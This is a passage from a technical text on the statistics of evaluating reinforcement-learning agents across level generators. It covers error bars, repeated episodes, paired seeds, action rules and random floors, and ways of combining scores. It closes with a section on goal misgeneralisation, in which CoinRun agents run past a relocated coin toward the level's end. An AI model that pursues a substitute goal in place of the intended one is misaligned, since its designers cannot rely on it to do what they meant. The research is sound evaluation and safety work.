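After training, the experimenter scores each agent on each test generator. The score is an average over a sample of levels, so its precision depends mainly on the number of levels. To interpret the score, the experimenter also needs to know how the agent chose its actions during the test and what an agent that had learned nothing would have scored on the same levels.

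### The standard error of a success rate

Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of L random levels from a generator, and would solve a share p of all the levels the generator can produce. Each attempt counts as 1 or 0 and has variance p(1 − p), so the observed success rate has a standard error of

√[p(1 − p)/L].

In percentage points, this gives:

| Levels | True success rate 50% | 90% | 99% |
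|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With 100 levels, the 95% interval for a success rate near 50% extends about two standard errors, or ten percentage points, to each side. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy.

A thousand levels per generator is a sensible default, and Jestel and colleagues used it. *WATERFALL* (2026), which describes a system that designs reward functions automatically, also used 1,000 episodes per agent wherever the simulator was fast enough, because that keeps the standard error at or below 1.6 percentage points. With a limit of 512 steps per episode, 1,000 episodes take at most 512,000 steps, about half a percent of the 100 million steps for which each navigation agent trained. Testing on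 10,000 levels from each of four generators could take a fifth as many steps as the training.

### Repeated episodes on the same level

The formula assumes independent attempts. If the agent instead makes m attempts at each level, attempts at the same level tend to have the same outcome, because some levels are easy and others hard. Let σ² = p(1 − p) be the variance of one attempt and ρ the correlation between two attempts at the same level. The sum of m attempts at one level has a variance made up of m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the level's average:

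σ²[m + m(m − 1)ρ]/m² = (σ²/m)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Averaging over L independent levels divides this by L:

Var = σ²/(Lm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor σ²/(Lm) is the variance that the mean of Lm independent attempts would have. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which statisticians use when they sample people in groups. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to calculate how many more students a trial needs when it assigns whole seminar groups to a teaching method. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

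With 100 levels, ten attempts at each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 episodes give about as much precision as 182 independent ones. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for one attempt at each of 1,000 levels. More attempts at the same 100 levels would barely reduce the standard error, because the effective number of episodes can never exceed L/ρ, which is 200 here.

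If neither the agent nor the environment is random, ρ is 1 and every repeat of a level produces the same episode. This happens in Procgen when an agent always takes its most probable action, because Cobbe and colleagues made all sixteen games deterministic once the level is fixed.

For agents that act with some randomness, ρ is lower but still large compared with education, where most measured values lie between 0 and 0.20. The variances that Reveron-Fonseca reports for grid-world agents without memory imply a ρ of about 0.45 for a single agent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their language-model agents 64 times on each question of two benchmarks and found values from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value came from an agent that answered 6.6% of the hardest questions correctly.

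The right standard error also depends on whether the claim concerns the tested levels or new ones. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding model made eight attempts at each of 128 programming tasks, in two sessions of four. It failed 83 tasks every time, solved ten every time and had mixed results on 35. For one session of 512 runs, the formula for independent attempts gives a standard error of 1.75 points. If the claim concerns only those 128 tasks, the standard error is 1.01 points, because differences in difficulty between the tasks are not a source of error. If it concerns new tasks of the same kind, the standard error rises to about 3.0 points, based on the ρ of about 0.66 implied by the reported variances.

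Mustahsan and colleagues recommend spreading a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible, for the same reason that it is better to use more generators than to train more agents on each. However, their formula for confidence intervals divides by the total number of runs, as if all the runs were independent. With ρ = 0.5 and 64 runs per task, the formula would give an interval 5.7 times too narrow for a claim about new tasks.

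A simple way to avoid this mistake is to average the attempts at each level and calculate the standard error from the spread of the L averages. If some levels have more attempts than others, the experimenter can use the clustered standard error in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Its square is the ordinary squared standard error plus a term for every pair of attempts at the same level, which is the product of their deviations from the overall average.

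Repeats are still useful when levels are scarce, as with five hand-made ones, or when the experimenter wants to estimate ρ. Two attempts per level are enough for that. If the outcomes differ on a share d of the levels, then

ρ = 1 − d/[2p(1 − p)].

An agent that succeeds in 60% of attempts and has different outcomes on 24% of levels has a ρ of 0.5.

### When more levels stop helping

A claim about a training method also has to allow for differences between agents. Suppose the method produces S agents whose true success rates have a standard deviation of σ_A, and each makes one attempt at each of its own L levels. The variance of their average is then

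[σ_A² + p(1 − p)/L]/S.

With a spread of 5 points between agents and a success rate of 50%, the two terms in the brackets are equal at 100 levels. Five agents then give a standard error of 3.2 points. Using 1,000 levels reduces it to 2.3, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 2.2. Ten agents with 100 levels each also reach 2.2, so beyond about 1,000 levels only training more agents helps. If the spread between agents were 2 points, the terms would be equal at 625 levels, and using several thousand levels would be worthwhile.

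If all agents are tested on the same levels, as with the 64 grid-world maps, training more agents can't average out the effect of an unusually easy sample. A claim about the method's absolute success rate therefore needs many levels.

Reveron-Fonseca rescored finished agents on the same maps with the same weights to measure how much repeated evaluation helps. Using three evaluations per agent instead of one reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36. Repeats helped much more with a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task, which required two consecutive scores above a threshold during training. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variation in that verdict, and replaying the saved checkpoints changed it for 8 of 30 agents. Three evaluations reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference in the share of agents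 that acquired the task from 93 to 46, which was still far more than comparing average success required.

Running too few evaluation episodes can make agents look more different than they are. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents per algorithm on each of five Atari games and had every agent play 100 games. In some cases all ten agents had much the same wide spread of scores, so a researcher who recorded only one game from each would have mistaken chance variation between games for differences between agents. For one algorithm on *Q\*bert*, scores fell into two clusters, and scores near the average of 2,425 were among the rarest. Clary and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole distribution of scores, which takes little extra work once the episodes have been run.

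### The same levels for every agent

For a comparison between two agents, the variance of the difference between their averages A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

If both agents attempt the same levels, the covariance between their results is usually positive, because a hard maze tends to be hard for both. Suppose again that one agent solves 60% of levels and the other 70%. If the weaker agent is the only one to solve 5% of the levels, and the stronger agent is the only one to solve another 15%, their results agree on the remaining 80%. About 155 shared levels are then enough to detect the difference, instead of 356 separate levels for each agent. McNemar's test is the usual one for such data, and it uses only the levels on which the results differ.

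Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows how much pairing can help when all randomness comes from shared seeds. The experiment compared learned tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy, using 22 seeds for each of three goals. The correlation between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the goal and the outcome. For one goal, the 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 when Sharma analysed the runs as pairs. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which leaves the direction of the change uncertain.

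Those seeds controlled training as well as testing, and the correlation probably arose because each seed led both versions to a similar tax regime. Agents that learn in different ways may not show this correlation, as in the grid-world experiment, where sharing training seeds barely helped. If the correlation is negative, pairing increases the variance. Sharing level seeds is safer because it requires only that roughly the same levels are difficult for both agents.

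The generator needs its own random stream. If it shares one with the agent's action choices, two agents that take different numbers of steps in the first episode will face different levels from the second episode on.

### Failures that never appear in the test

If an agent solves every test level, the standard-error formula gives zero, which is clearly wrong. Suppose its true failure rate is f. The chance of n successes on n independent levels is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

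f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. After 20 trials of a real robot without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the bound to trained agents and calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure rule out a failure rate of 5% or more at 90% confidence.

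If a rare kind of level makes up a fraction *a* of the generator's output, the chance that a test on *n* levels includes none of that kind is (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

| Levels | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 type | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 0 | 5% |

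The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of language models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of passing a test of 313 prompts with no harmful output.

Both formulas count independent levels, so ten attempts at each of 100 levels give n = 100, not 1,000. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) shows the difference this makes. It re-ran coding agents' solutions under an offline policy to see whether any would lose its original verdict, and none did. For a group of solutions spread over 25 tasks, treating every solution as independent gives an upper limit of 4.95% on the rate of lost verdicts. Treating only the tasks as independent gives an upper limit of 11.29% on the share of tasks with a lost verdict.

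If the agent sometimes succeeds on a rare type of level, a single encounter may also fail to reveal the weakness. An experimenter who already suspects a type of level can test it more efficiently by generating, say, 200 levels of that type and reporting the score separately. That score should carry the weight a in the overall average. A large random sample is the only protection against weaknesses on types of level that nobody has thought of.

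An agent may fail some levels because the generator made them impossible to solve. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each Procgen game are solvable, but they don't guarantee it. A failure rate below 1% might therefore consist entirely of impossible levels, so the experimenter has to inspect the failed levels before attributing the failures to the agent.

### The action rule and the random floor

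During a test, an agent whose policy gives each action a probability can either *sample* from those probabilities, as it does in training, or act *greedily* by always taking the most probable action. Keshari (2026) shows in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that this choice can decide whether an agent seems to have learned anything.

Keshari trained PPO agents on eight Procgen games in their easy setting, with 200 training levels per game and 8 million steps per agent. Two network designs and three training seeds gave six agents per game, or 48 final checkpoints. Every checkpoint played three seeded draws of 128 episodes on the training levels and three on 100 held-out levels, under both rules. An agent that chose uniformly at random among the fifteen actions played the same draws, and its average return is the *random floor*. The table shows average returns on held-out levels,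 and its last column gives the result of a significance test corrected for the eight comparisons.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy | Sampled compared with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | above |
| fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | above |
| bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | inconclusive |
| coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | above |
| miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | above |
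| dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | above |
| bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | inconclusive |
| heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | inconclusive |

In miner, the agents earned five times the floor when they sampled their actions, but all six did worse than random play when they acted greedily. In fruitbot, all six did better acting greedily than sampling, so no constant correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

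Keshari considers two explanations for the greedy failures. A greedy agent may repeat a move that doesn't work, where a random agent would eventually try something else. The problem may also come from duplicate actions, since several of the fifteen actions often do the same thing, and in fruitbot only four are distinct. If a policy splits the probability of its preferred move among three duplicates, a different action can become the most probable. But adding up the probabilities of duplicates before choosing lowered the scores further, to 0.47 in miner and 0.08 in heist. Repetition is therefore the more likely explanation, though the experiment does not isolate it.

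Duplicate actions also distort *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. Researchers may take high entropy as a sign that an agent hasn't learned what to do. By Keshari's thresholds, entropy was high enough to flag six of the eight games, but in four of those six the sampled agents were clearly above the floor. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from actions with identical effects.

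In heist, where the reward for a level is either 10 or 0, the sampled agents solved about 29% of held-out levels and random play solved about 32%. This doesn't prove that the agents were no better than chance, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points below random play to 3 above it, and an equivalence test did not pass. It does affect how the generalisation gap should be read. Training heist agents for 25 million steps, also with more parallel environments, raised their return on training levels from 4.42 to 6.94, but their held-out return was still only 3.00. The gap grew from 1.54 to 3.94 because the agents improved on the training levels while their performance on new ones stayed near chance.

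The choice of levels mattered too. Unless the user sets a seed, Procgen draws a different selection of levels each time. When Keshari compared the two network designs on held-out heist levels, the p-value was 0.028 on one of the three draws and 0.27 on another. The three draws also cover at most 100 different held-out levels per game, so their 384 episodes average about four per level. That suits a comparison with the floor on the same levels, but if ρ = 0.5, the 384 episodes would provide only as much evidence about new levels as roughly 160 independent episodes.

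Keshari examined the released evaluation code of twelve earlier Procgen projects to see how researchers choose an agent's actions during testing. Eleven of the projects test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions for the kind of agent studied here. Nine of the eleven don't set this rule explicitly in the code that runs the test, but inherit it from a default or from the training loop. Six report a running average collected during training, which mixes scores from several versions of the policy. Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong, and each project used the same procedure for its training and test scores.

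The agents in this experiment were trained briefly and were weak by Procgen standards, and there were only six per game. The two rules should differ less for agents that strongly prefer one action, as they did in starpilot. Some navigation failures may also depend on the rule. The maze specialist of Jestel and colleagues, which acted without random exploration, might have stopped circling its goal if its actions had been partly random. Since testing takes little compute, it is best to report results under both rules and decide beforehand which one counts.

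### A floor and a ceiling for each generator

A random-agent floor measured on one generator is not valid for another, because random play succeeds more often in small or open levels. Even two samples from the same generator can have different floors. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid worlds, a random agent solved 15.6% of one set of maps and 14.1% of another. In heist, Keshari's random agent scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones. That is a generalisation gap of 0.39 for an agent that had learned nothing, although a difference of this size could easily be chance.

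Random play is also an easy reference to beat. For Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues calculated the minimum score by training a blind agent, which could not see the game but could still learn habits that work on most levels, such as running to the right. In dodgeball, the blind agent's score is 1.5. Keshari's sampled agents scored 1.09, so they beat random play but not the blind agent. If there is enough compute for one more training run per generator, a blind agent is a more informative reference than random play.

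The best achievable score also differs between generators. Eleven Procgen games have a maximum that follows from their rules. For three others, Cobbe and colleagues generated many levels and averaged the highest reward available in each. For the remaining two, they used the score of an agent trained for 8 billion steps. In miner, the maximum is 13 in the easy setting and 20 in the hard one, while the minimum is 1.5 in both. A return of 6 therefore covers 39% of the range in the easy setting and 24% in the hard one.

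When an environment's rules don't provide an upper reference, a scripted solver can. Jestel and colleagues wrote a simple controller that follows a path planner's route at a fixed speed. At 1 metre per second, it solved 96.8% of mazes and 92.5% of Wave Function Collapse maps. The agent trained on all four generators solved only 76.7% of the mazes, but it solved about as many of the Wave Function Collapse maps as the controller did (93.2%). The controller's score is not a true ceiling, because learned agents that received directions from the planner solved 97.9% of the Wave Function Collapse maps. The controller also needs tuning, because raising its speed to 1.5 metres per second cut its success on mazes to 34%. It has access to the map, which the agent lacks, so part of any shortfall may come from missing information.

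Both references depend on the step limit. With more time, a random agent reaches more goals by chance, and a good agent can reach more distant ones. The limit can also affect which learning method looks best. Reveron-Fonseca cut episodes off after 32 steps and reduced the reward for later success. On new maps, agents with memory solved 95.0%, while agents of the same size without memory solved 65.1%. When the agents without memory also received the current step number, they solved 91.7%, so most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing the time. If another generator is tested with a different step limit, the ranking of methods could therefore change for reasons unrelated to the layout of the levels.

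This checklist covers what a reader needs to interpret or repeat an evaluation. The example entries are for maze agents trained for 256 million steps.

| State | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Final weights after 256 million steps, whatever their score |
| Action rule | Sampled as the main result, greedy alongside it |
| Step limit | 500 steps, timeouts count as failures, agent does not observe the step number |
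| Level seeds | 900,000 to 900,999 under each generator, one episode per level, same levels for all agents and references |
| Floor | Random agent and blind agent, measured separately for each generator |
| Ceiling | Share of each generator's test levels whose shortest route fits within the step limit |

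## Combining scores across generators and reaching a verdict

The test produces a table of each method's average score under each generator. To reach a verdict, the experimenter has to combine the scores across generators into one number and estimate how uncertain that number is. A poor choice in either step can reverse the conclusion even if every score in the table is accurate.

### Scores on different scales

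Whiteson and colleagues use temperatures to show why averages can mislead. Take two pairs of readings, (−32 °C, 130 °F) and (−10 °C, 100 °F). Anyone who ignores the units gets an average of 49 for the first pair and 45 for the second, so the first seems warmer. In Celsius throughout, the averages are 11.2 and 13.9, and the second pair is warmer. (The paper gives 4 and 7, apparently a slip in the conversion, but in the same order.)

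Rewards have arbitrary units as well. An agent in Mountain Car loses 1 point per step, but the best policy would be the same if it lost 1,000. If one generator in a family used the larger penalty, that generator's scores would dominate almost any average over the family.

Success rates at least share a scale. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) calls averages of incomparable results meaningless but treats sets of related problems as a different case. Most generator families are such sets. Even so, equal differences in success rate may not be equally important. A five-point gain can mean that an agent halves its failures, from 10% to 5%, or that it solves 25% of levels instead of 20%.

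A common remedy is to place each score between the floor and the ceiling for its generator:

normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Normalising also changes how much each generator counts. If random play solves 5% of one generator's levels and the best agent solves 95%, a gain of 3 percentage points becomes 3.3 normalised points. If those rates are 40% and 60% for another generator, the same gain becomes 15 normalised points. Chance errors grow by the same factor, so a generator with a narrow range needs either more agents and levels or to have its score reported separately.

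Dividing by a rival method's score is riskier. Suppose method A scores 20 and 80 under two generators, and method B scores 40 under both. Dividing B's scores by A's gives 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B seems 25% better. Dividing A's scores by B's also gives an average of 1.25, so A seems 25% better. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) warn in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that averaged ratios can produce an arbitrary ranking for this reason. Procgen researchers often divided scores by those of PPO. Agarwal and colleagues found that a few games then dominated the mean, and they recommend using Procgen's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead.

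Giving every generator equal weight is also a choice. If a family has four variants of Prim's algorithm and one version of Wave Function Collapse, equal weights give Prim's algorithm four fifths of the total. That is fine if the experimenter drew the generators by the family's rule, which already determines how often each kind should appear. For generators written by hand, the experimenter should choose the weights before seeing any scores. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examine letting an imaginary opponent pick the weights, so that no method can come first merely because the weights favour it. This makes the results less precise. With 100 seeds per algorithm and environment, the average confidence interval was 0.183 wide, compared with 0.150 for equal weights.

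### What each summary is for

The next table applies four summaries to the navigation agents of Jestel and colleagues. *Regret* is the best achievable score under a generator minus the agent's own score:

regret(π, g) = max_{π′} J(π′, g) − J(π, g)

The true maximum is unknown here, so the table uses the best score any of the five agents reached on each kind of map. All figures except the last column are in percent or percentage points.

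| Agent | Mean | Worst generator | Largest regret | Generators on which it beats the maze specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse specialist | 50.7 | 3.3 (mazes) | 73.4 (mazes) | 2 of 4 |
| Maze specialist | 66.8 | 41.9 (WFC) | 51.5 (WFC) | – |
| Graph specialist | 80.5 | 50.9 (mazes) | 25.8 (mazes) | 3 of 4 |
| WFC specialist | 86.1 | 58.9 (mazes) | 17.8 (mazes) | 3 of 4 |
| Combined agent | 91.5 | 76.7 (mazes) | 0.4 (sparse) | 4 of 4 |

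The mean suits someone who will use the agent under many generators and can accept a bad result on one in exchange for good results on others. The interquartile mean is a poor substitute because it drops the lowest quarter of scores. With four generators, that quarter can be every score from the one generator where the method fails.

The worst score matters to someone who will use the agent in a single unknown building and can't tolerate a failure. However, the lowest of several noisy measurements is usually too low. If an agent's true success rate were 80% under all ten generators and each measurement had a standard error of 3 points, the lowest measurement would average about 75%. *No Regrets* (2024), which compares methods for choosing training levels, avoids this bias by testing twice. Each agent made ten attempts at each of 10,000 random solvable levels. The team then picked the levels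 with that agent's lowest success rates, ran it on them again and reported only the second set of results. In a simulated navigation task, the methods had similar success rates over all levels but differed on their worst ones. An experimenter can do the same with generators, using one set of levels to find the generator with the lowest score and a new set from that generator to measure the score.

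The worst generator tested is probably not the worst in the family. After K random draws, the next generator has a 1 in K + 1 chance of being worse than all of them, which is 9% for K = 10.

A low score may mean only that a generator is hard. The combined agent's worst score is on mazes, but no other agent in the table did better there, so its regret on mazes is zero. Regret is therefore the better guide to where an agent could improve, though it depends on the reference. Learned agents with directions from a path planner solved 98.8% of mazes, and measured against them, the combined agent's regret is 22 points. In an experiment in *No Regrets*, training levels were chosen by the agent's failure rate, without a reference. This worked well when all the levels were solvable, but poorly otherwise, because the procedure favoured impossible levels.

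The last summary is the probability that one method beats another on a randomly chosen generator. Whiteson and colleagues recommend it for families of very different tasks because it doesn't require scores to share a common scale. However, it ignores the size of the difference. For example, the maze specialist's mean is 16 points above the sparse specialist's, yet each wins on two of the four kinds of map.

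This probability also depends on whether one compares single agents or averages. When Agarwal and colleagues compared individual runs, they found that several improvements claimed on Procgen had only a 50–70% chance of appearing on a random game. Suppose method A is 2 points better than B under every generator, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single agent from A then beats a single agent from B only 61% of the time. To find out under how many generators A is better, the experimenter has to average each method's scores over its agents first.

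### An experiment in which the highest average misled

Whiteson and colleagues tried both the average and the pairwise comparison on a learning method called tile coding, which divides the range of each observed quantity, such as the car's position, into cells and learns separate values for each cell. The designer normally has to specify the range in advance, and a range that is too wide wastes most of the cells on observations that never occur.

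The team compared three types of agent. The adaptive agent spread its cells over the range of values it had observed so far, and whenever a value fell outside that range, it transferred what it had learned to a wider one. The baseline used one fixed range, wide enough for every environment in the experiment. The third, which the team called the "cheater", received the exact range for each environment.

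The three families of environments were based on standard control exercises: Mountain Car, Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed arm) and Puddle World (crossing a plane while avoiding puddles). Each environment added random noise to the effect of every action, up to a limit chosen at random for that environment. It also stretched, shifted, inverted or bent the observed values, so their ranges varied widely. Each environment was equally likely to start every episode from the same position or to start each one from a random position.

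Each type of agent had 3,024 candidate configurations, one for each combination of seven learning rates, nine values of a parameter that controls how far back credit for a reward reaches, four tiling counts, four cell counts and three layouts. Within each family, every candidate learned for 70,000 steps in each of 25 tuning environments. The candidate with the highest average reward per episode then learned from scratch in 100 new test environments.

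The adaptive agents did significantly better than the baseline in all three families and roughly matched the fully informed agents. In pairwise comparisons, the adaptive agent was more likely than not to beat the baseline in a random environment, while the comparison with the informed agent was inconclusive. The team admits that it designed the families to favour adaptation, so the experiment is better evidence for the test procedure than for the learning method. In a single environment, a designer could have found the right range by trial and error, and adaptation would have had no visible benefit.

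When the team merged the three families into one, they chose one adaptive configuration by its average score and another by Copeland's method, a voting rule that favours the candidate with the best record in head-to-head contests. The configuration with the highest average was significantly worse in the pairwise comparison. Penalties were much larger in Mountain Car than in Puddle World, so Mountain Car probably dominated the average. The pairwise comparison naturally favours a configuration chosen by pairwise contests, so the result does not prove that Copeland's choice was better in every sense. But the average depended on reward scales that nobody had set to reflect how much each family should count.

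### An interval with generators as the unit

Suppose an experimenter has compared two methods under G randomly drawn generators, retraining both each time. Let d_g be the average difference between the methods under generator g. With d̄ as the mean of these G effects and s as their standard deviation, the 95% interval for the family's average effect is

d̄ ± t · s/√G,

where t comes from Student's distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. Demšar makes the same point about data sets: the sample size is the number of data sets, however many runs each one receives.

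If the effects on five generators are +6, +4, +7, −3 and +5 points, the mean is 3.8, the standard deviation is 3.96 and the standard error is 1.77. With four degrees of freedom, the critical t value is 2.78, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 8.7. Method A looks better, but the data are also compatible with no average difference.

Now suppose that each effect is an average over ten pairs of agents, whose differences vary with a standard deviation of 5 points under any one generator. The ten pairs under a generator share its effect, so an analysis that treats all 50 pairs as independent gives an interval that excludes zero but is too narrow, from 2.1 to 5.5. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) shows that when each training seed is tested in K environments with N attempts in each, resampling all the attempts as if they were independent shrinks the variance due to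 seeds by a factor of KN. Here generators are the outermost level, with ten pairs under each, so the variance due to generators shrinks by a factor of ten.

Some published intervals are narrow because they treat the set of tasks as fixed and do not cover new ones. Patterson and colleagues compute one such interval by pooling 60 runs from several environments into one precise comparison. The stratified bootstrap of Agarwal and colleagues also treats the tasks as fixed.

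For a claim about new generators, a bootstrap has to resample whole generators first, as *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) does with tasks. With few generators, the bootstrap is too optimistic. For the five effects above, the usual percentile version gives an interval from about 0.2 to 6.2, which excludes zero. In tests by Jordan, Chandak and colleagues with ten samples per algorithm and environment, bootstrap intervals failed 11% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The t-interval is safer for small G, but it assumes roughly normal effects, and five values are too few to check that.

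If the same finished agents attempt levels from every generator, the experimenter has to resample agents and generators separately. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) resamples seeds and tasks separately in this way, but does not rely on the resulting interval because it has only three seeds and eight tasks.

An interval for the average is also too narrow for predicting the effect on a single new generator. The 95% range for that effect is d̄ ± t · s√(1 + 1/G), or −8.2 to 15.8 points in the example, which includes the chance error of an average over ten pairs. More generators would make the estimate of the average more precise, but this range would stay wide as long as the effects themselves vary.

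### Counting the generators that agree

The sign test uses only the direction of each effect. If neither method had an advantage, A would win on each generator with probability one half, and the same method would win on all G generators with probability 2 × (1/2)^G. This is 0.0625 for five generators and 0.031 for six, so a two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six generators, with the same method winning on all of them. If one generator goes the other way, at least nine are needed. In Demšar's table, five out of five is enough. The table is labelled "two-tailed", but its values at the 5% level fit a one-sided test.

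The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks the effects by size, which makes it more powerful than the sign test in most cases. It too needs six generators to reach the 5% level. In the example, the only negative effect is the smallest in size, and the p-value is 0.125.

Counting only the generators on which the difference is significant by itself discards evidence, as Demšar shows. If A beat B on all of a thousand data sets, but never significantly, chance could not plausibly explain the whole series.

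Even if one method scores higher on all ten generators tested, the other could still score higher on up to about 26% of the generator family, by the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 generators without an exception.

### A decision rule written before the runs

An experimenter who looks for an explanation after seeing the results can nearly always find one that fits. In the example, suppose the generator with the effect of −3 is the only one whose mazes have loops. The other four average 5.5 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 7.6. The exceptional generator probably differs from the others in several ways, and any of these differences would explain the exception equally well, so these results alone don't establish that the finding holds except where there are loops.

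The rule should therefore name in advance the suspect setting and m, the smallest effect that matters. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) use a similar threshold for comparing classifiers, treating two as practically equivalent if they differ by less than 1 percentage point. This lets them distinguish equivalence from insufficient data, which an ordinary significance test does not. For one pair of classifiers, the test found no significant difference on 35 of 54 data sets. Their analysis found the classifiers equivalent on six of the 35 and had too little data to decide on the other 29.

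For a family with one named setting, such as loops, the experimenter draws at least six generators with loops and six without, calculates an interval for each group, and applies this rule:

| Verdict | Condition | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Both intervals lie above m | The effect, for the whole family |
| Depends on the setting | Only one interval lies above m, and the interval for the difference between the groups excludes zero | The effect, with the setting named |
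| Negligible | Both intervals lie between −m and m | No difference that matters |
| Undecided | Anything else | The intervals, without a claim |

Suppose m is 2 points and the effects are as follows:

| Generators | Effects | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | 6, 4, 7, 5, 8, 6 | 6.0 | 4.5 to 7.5 |
| With loops | −3, 1, −2, 2, −4, 0 | −1.0 | −3.5 to 1.5 |
| All twelve | | 2.5 | −0.1 to 5.1 |

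The difference between the groups is 7 points, with an interval from 4.4 to 9.6, so the finding depends on whether the mazes have loops. The whole interval for mazes with loops lies below 2 points, so the experimenter can also conclude that A has no worthwhile advantage there. The average over all twelve generators would have been inconclusive. If the rule names several settings, each test of a difference between groups needs a stricter threshold. The simplest correction, which Patterson and colleagues describe for comparisons of several algorithms, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

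The rule should also fix the summary measure, the floors and ceilings, the weights, the number of agents and the treatment of failed runs. The experimenter can check that m is realistic by repeating one comparison with nothing changed. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* re-ran an unchanged agent on the same tasks three days later. The average stayed the same, but the interval for the difference ran from −7 to +7 points, so the paper treats differences of a few points on those tasks as ordinary variation between runs.

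The original five generators leave the finding undecided. If the mean and spread stayed the same, it would take seven generators to put the whole interval above zero and 22 to put it above 2 points. The experimenter should decide how many to add before running any of them. If they instead added one at a time and stopped as soon as the interval cleared the threshold, each new generator would be another chance to clear it by luck, and a method with no real advantage would pass much more often than the 95% interval suggests.

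## A finding that changes with the generator: goal misgeneralisation

An agent that fails on a new generator may have lost its skill, like the navigation agent that drove into maze walls after training among scattered obstacles. It may also still have the skill but use it to pursue a goal its designers did not want, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Whether this happens can depend on a single generator setting, so it is a good case study for the methods described above.

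### An agent that runs past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. One used CoinRun, where the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that runs to the right therefore earn the same reward. The team trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

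Testing on held-out levels from the original generator would not have exposed this, however many were used, because the coin is at the right-hand end in all of them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. A *distinguishing level* is one in which the intended goal and the substitute goal lead to different behaviour, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle.

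Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and doing it in more levels helped further. They also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Even agents trained without any of these altered levels touched the visible coin more often than that, so they did not ignore it completely.

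A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position differently. Spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with cheese in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to that corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The 2% figure therefore applies to one game and one way of altering it.

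### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

A low score on distinguishing levels does not by itself show that an agent has the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition also requires that the agent's path be more probable for a policy that pursues some goal than for one that pursues none. In a small grid world, they calculated that paths to the wrong place had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed policy, compared with 0.07 for paths that showed lost skill. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition requires low reward in the new environment but doesn't specify what counts as "low reward".

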